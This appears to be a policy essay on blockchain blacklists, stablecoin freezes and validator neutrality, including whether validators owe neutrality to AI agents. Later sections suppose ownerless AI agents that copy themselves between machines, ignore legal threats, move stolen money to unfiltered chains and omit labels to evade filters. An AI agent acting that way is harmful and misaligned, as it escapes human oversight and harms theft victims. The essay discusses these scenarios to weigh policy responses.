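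Some evidence suggests that blacklists grow. Osmosis began by blocking withdrawals to addresses under US sanctions, later froze a thief's account, and then restricted about 84,000 wallets, most of them owned by people who had done nothing wrong. Tether refused to freeze Tornado Cash addresses in 2022 but was voluntarily freezing sanctioned addresses by the end of 2023. But VeChain, BNB Chain and Sui used their lists against large thefts, and there is no sign that they used them against political opponents.

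Resistance has also stopped some blacklists before they took effect. After the FBI shut down the drug market Silk Road in 2013, the Bitcoin developer Mike Hearn suggested marking coins that had passed through addresses the government considered criminal. De Filippi and Mannan write that the idea failed because nobody could force miners to install the software.

Defenders of blacklists can answer that police powers also grow, and that the usual remedy is to limit them. A chain could publish every entry, give it an end date and require a vote to extend it. These limits would help with lists that validators control openly, but less with private requests, which may have prompted many of the issuers' freezes. The growth of blacklisting is fairly well documented, but the abuse critics fear mostly hasn't happened yet. People who agree on this can still disagree about how much risk of future abuse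 to accept in order to stop thefts now.

A related objection is that one government's list binds people everywhere. If US validators fear liability, they will ignore a transaction involving a listed address even if both parties live in countries where it is legal. De Filippi and Mannan call this "infrastructural imperialism". Wadhwa and colleagues note that there is no global sanctions list, so a cautious validator would have to reconcile the lists of every country that might have authority over it. Paradigm warns that governments with different values would copy the United States, and that each country might get its own "compliant" blockchain.

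How bad this would be depends on whether validators filter only their own blocks. In 2022, when most of Ethereum's blocks came through filtering relays, the average Tornado Cash transaction waited about 13 seconds longer, wherever its sender lived. Suppose three groups of countries each have 30% of block production, apply their own lists, and accept one another's blocks. A transaction listed by only one group would wait 17 seconds on average instead of 12, and one listed by all three would wait two minutes. Partial censorship therefore has little effect on a dissident listed by one government, and delays a thief listed by all of them somewhat more without stopping the theft.

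Paradigm's warning makes more sense if validators reject each other's blocks. Validators in one country might then vote against a block because of a payment that another country's law allows, and the chain could split. But issuer freezes already cross borders without splitting the chain. Tether, for example, froze a Texas company's coins at the request of Bulgarian police. Whether governments should be able to have foreigners' coins frozen is a political question that measuring delays can't answer.

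### Innocent people and reluctant judges

Every list will include some innocent people and harm others who once dealt with someone on it. De Filippi and Mannan report that after the Tornado Cash sanctions, the exchange dYdX suspended accounts whose owners had previously interacted with some of the listed addresses. Circle froze the wallets of 16 businesses because of a lawsuit that had nothing to do with most of their customers. Better detection would reduce such errors but not eliminate them, because harmful addresses are rare and even an accurate detector would flag some harmless ones.

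These are strong reasons for caution, but not particularly good reasons for protecting only the base layer, because an exchange and an issuer made the mistakes just described. If validators stay neutral and governments put more pressure on applications and issuers, innocent people will still lose access to their money. But they can complain to a company, which can correct a mistake without asking validators to install new software.

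Supporters of intervention rightly point out that theft victims are innocent too, but that doesn't settle how many wrongful freezes are acceptable for each theft stopped. Better records of mistakes would at least let people see the tradeoff they were making.

Boss and Bodó raise a different problem, which legal scholars call responsibilisation. A government makes private companies responsible for a task that used to belong to the state, and may punish them if they fail. The companies don't exist to serve the public, and they don't have to be open, consistent or impartial as a court does. A validator earns almost nothing from any one transaction, so if including the wrong one could bring a fine, it will refuse whenever it is in doubt. Screening might also attract more demands, because a validator that has shown it can screen for one thing will find it harder to explain why it doesn't screen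 for another.

One reply is that comparing an address with a list requires no judgement, and relays have done it since 2022. Boss and Bodó themselves conclude that Ethereum can comply with regulation up to a point, especially when the rules are simple. So a validator could reasonably handle a short official list, but it could not decide within a 12-second slot whether a new contract is an AI agent's pyramid scheme or an honest savings product. Lists may not stay short either, as the one attached to Binance's court order shows.

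So far, the fear of liability is based on a forecast rather than on actual penalties. Lawsuits against stablecoin issuers give an idea of what could happen. Circle faces one for freezing too little, and Tether faced one for freezing too much.

### Would users and criminals leave?

A blockchain is useful only if people expect others to keep using it. Buterin argues that everyone must therefore be able to see that the rules are fair, and that everyone else can see this too. If users suspected that validators could be turned against them, some would leave, and the rest would have less reason to stay. In The Block's *Ethereum is grappling with the risk of censorship after the merge*, Anthony Sassano, co-founder of the education site EthHub, said he would consider Ethereum a failed experiment and move on if its base layer ended up censoring permanently.

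Most users seem to tolerate transaction filtering and issuers' discretion over which addresses to freeze. USDT and USDC remain the dominant stablecoins even though their issuers can freeze any address, and few people switched tokens after Circle let the Drift thieves move the stolen money. The amount of staked ether reached a record in September 2026, four years after filtering began.

Nobody has tested how users would react to full censorship on Ethereum. In 2022 and 2023, people who disliked filtering could stay on Ethereum and use other relays, as many validators did. A chain-level blacklist would remove that option. When Ethereum changed its ledger in 2016 to return The DAO's money, a minority of users split off, even though the change benefited victims of a theft. How many would leave over a blacklist today is a factual question, and the available evidence shows only that mild, avoidable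 filtering doesn't drive most people away.

Paradigm also predicts that filtering would push activity to places with less oversight. Validators would leave the United States, regulators would lose influence over the technology, and investigators would find it harder to trace illicit money.

A related worry, that criminals would turn to services that don't filter, has good support. After the Binance theft, more than $600 million of the stolen money went through THORChain, whose operators say they don't censor transactions. An AI agent could make the same choice, and faster. Paradigm's prediction is weaker. Coinbase, a US company, is still one of Ethereum's largest stakers. Even if every US validator moved abroad, Ethereum's ledger would stay public, and tracing companies could follow money on it just as well. Investigators would lose companies that answer subpoenas, but validators know little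 about the people whose transactions they process. Companies based abroad can also cooperate, as Tether has by freezing far more than Circle, which is based in the US.

### The case for intervening

People who want validators to act can point out that much of the industry already isn't neutral. Issuers regularly freeze stablecoins, and several blockchains have frozen stolen coins themselves. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Balancing Code and Law* describes the question of whether to regulate blockchains as settled, with only how to do it left to decide.

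Some chains already freeze funds, but that doesn't show that they should. It may even strengthen the case for leaving Ethereum and Bitcoin alone, because people who want protection from thieves can already choose a chain that freezes funds, and people who fear censorship need a chain that doesn't. However, thieves and harmful agents can choose too, so someone who uses a chain with a blacklist can still lose money to an agent that quickly moves it to a chain without one.

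A more serious argument is that neutrality is a choice that harms some people. A builder that knowingly includes a thief's transaction collects a fee and helps complete the theft. Few people would defend a carrier that knowingly delivered a computer virus on the grounds that it treated all data alike, and Wu describes bans on viruses as clearly justified. Buterin's principle of efficacy also lends support to this argument, since a good mechanism has to solve the problems people care about as well as be fair.

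The case for neutrality depends largely on what a refusal would achieve. If half of Ethereum's block producers refused a thief's transfer, it would arrive about 12 seconds late on average, and the victim would almost certainly still lose the money. Those who include the transfer can therefore say, with some justification, that their neutrality made no difference. A chain-level blacklist can make a difference. On Sui, one froze most of the money stolen from Cetus, but such blacklists also split communities and give a small group power over everyone's accounts. People who argue about "censorship" in general often combine the modest drawbacks of refusals by block producers with the large benefits of blacklists, or the small benefits of refusals with the large drawbacks of blacklists.

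Each builder can argue that refusing a transaction would be pointless because others would include it, but builders who all act on this argument together guarantee that the transaction goes through. Someone who thinks it's wrong to knowingly help a thief, even when the help isn't needed, won't be persuaded by figures about delays, because the disagreement is about values.

The argument specific to AI is that validators may one day be the only ones who can act against a harmful agent. If an agent has no owner and copies itself between machines, there is nobody to arrest or sue. Allen and colleagues observe that bad reviews also do little, because they come only after the agent has done harm. An ordinary platform's operator could suspend the agent, but a decentralised system has no operator. Allen and colleagues also think AI agents respond less than people do to legal and reputational threats.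 The threat of prison might persuade a human thief to return the money, but it may not matter to an agent.

This argument would be stronger if such agents were known to exist. Qu and colleagues had found none by April, and any that did exist would run on a computer that somebody could unplug. But waiting until they exist is risky if a chain needs months to agree on a response. A chain could decide now who may propose an emergency block, what evidence they need and when the block expires, without blocking anyone yet. Opponents would answer that a procedure prepared for rogue agents is likely to be used for other purposes, and Osmosis gives them a reason to worry.

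### A neutral base with regulated edges

The most popular compromise keeps the base layer neutral and puts the controls elsewhere. Stablecoin issuers would freeze stolen coins, trading websites would screen their users, and exchanges would refuse to turn suspicious crypto into ordinary money. Paradigm says there are more appropriate places than the base layer to judge transactions. Wadhwa and colleagues compare this approach to Britain's Online Safety Act, which holds companies responsible for what happens on their platforms without regulating the protocols that carry the data. They would also exempt non-financial applications.

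Buterin's position on neutrality is compatible with a lender refusing to deal with some users. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin on Why Ethereum Must Stay Neutral*, he holds that the base layer has to be impartial, while the people who use it are free to disagree with and criticise one another.

In practice, it is hard to decide where the base layer ends. Many people use chains built on top of Ethereum, where an operator called a sequencer puts transactions in order. Paradigm counts sequencers as part of the base layer and wants regulators to leave them alone. Wadhwa and colleagues count them among the applications that regulators might look at instead. Both defend a neutral base layer with regulation outside it, but they disagree about whether a large part of Ethereum's traffic belongs to the base layer.

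Barczentewicz (2025), in *FOCIL on Ethereum and legally credible neutrality*, offers a better test, which is whether someone has real discretion over the transactions they handle or whether the rules and the market make discriminating pointless or very expensive. Those with little discretion should count as neutral infrastructure, and the law should concentrate on applications and exits, where companies make decisions about individual customers. Barczentewicz would also avoid giving validators duties that would be futile or would seriously damage the network.

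The test protects some participants at the base layer more than others. A validator that votes for any valid block has hardly any discretion. Builders have a great deal, and Barczentewicz's *Enshrined Proposer-Builder Separation (ePBS) on Ethereum and legally credible neutrality* calls them the focal point of discretion. Sui's validators, who can edit their own lists, would have trouble claiming that they had no choice. FOCIL's inclusion lists would have left Ethereum's builders and proposers with less discretion, so its withdrawal in December weakens their claim to neutral treatment for now.

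The Binance theft suggests that regulated edges would work well against an AI agent that holds USDC, as most do, and badly against one that holds ether.

Exits to ordinary money matter less for an agent than for a human thief. Allen and colleagues explain that US regulation has mostly applied where people exchange crypto for bank money. An agent that earns crypto from other agents and spends it on computing may never make that exchange. Marino and Juels add that as stablecoins spread, fewer users will need to visit an exchange. The edges that matter for agents are therefore issuers and the companies that rent out computers. If an agent holds only ether, trades through contracts that nobody can change, and finds a host that doesn't check its customers, the compromise offers no good way to disable it.

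Barczentewicz acknowledges that protecting infrastructure in this way makes law enforcement harder, according to the abstract published by ICLE, a US law and economics research centre. Supporters of a neutral base layer have to accept that some harmful agents will keep spending, just as supporters of private telephone calls accept that some criminals will use them. How much those agents could still spend is a factual question, and the answer could change quickly if agents started saving in ether. Whether that spending is acceptable in exchange for a payment system that no government or company can close to people depends on one's values.

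### Do validators owe neutrality to AI agents?

Most arguments for neutrality are about people, such as dissidents, foreigners and innocent businesses. The same blockchain rules apply to AI agents and people, which Allen and colleagues see as one of the attractions of crypto payments.

Wu warns that neutrality depends on "what set of subjects you choose to be neutral among". The rule "all men may vote" looks neutral if one considers only men, but it excludes women. His technical example is the internet, whose protocols were neutral among kinds of data that tolerate delay, such as email and web pages, but put voice and video at a disadvantage. The disadvantage arose because new uses appeared that the protocols suited less well, not because anyone changed the protocols.

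Treating AI agents and people identically could similarly leave people worse off. Ethereum's rule that higher fees get faster service is the same for everyone, but a program that monitors markets all night can find more profitable trades than a person can, so it can afford to outbid people for space in a busy block.

One position is that validators owe neutrality only to people, because only people have rights that censorship can violate. On this view, refusing a transaction because an AI signed it is no worse than barring delivery robots from a building. But most agents trade with somebody's money, so refusing the agent usually means refusing its owner. Only an agent without an owner would clearly be unprotected, and censoring it might still harm its customers.

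The opposite position is that neutrality is a property of the protocol's rule, not a right of whoever benefits from it. The protocol is neutral because it checks only a transaction's signature, serial number and fee. It therefore treats an agent's transactions like anyone else's, although nobody owes the agent that treatment. People who hold this position don't have to decide what rights an AI has, but it gives them no reason to keep the rule if agents begin to do a lot of damage with it.

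These positions rest on different values, but for now they lead to much the same policy, because a validator can't tell whether a person or an agent controls an address. To exclude agents reliably, a chain would have to require every user to prove that they are human. People could no longer use the chain without identifying themselves, and ordinary scripts that businesses have run for years would stop working. An agent's owner could still pass the check and then let the agent make the decisions. So even someone who thinks neutrality is only for people has a good reason to want a base layer that doesn't require this proof.

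Applications are in a different position. In his 2020 essay, Buterin accepted centralised methods of recognising unique humans and filtering out other accounts until better methods exist. That makes sense for a vote or a grant programme, where one person could pose as a thousand. A lending protocol might likewise offer larger loans to borrowers who prove they are human. Agents could still use the chain, and people who didn't want to prove they were human could borrow elsewhere.

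The policy question would become harder if wallets labelled transactions that an agent had decided on, perhaps because a law required it. Validators could then delay or refuse agents' transactions without requiring anything of human users. But agents trying to avoid the filter would leave the label off, so validators would mostly refuse transactions from agents with honest operators, which least need to be stopped.
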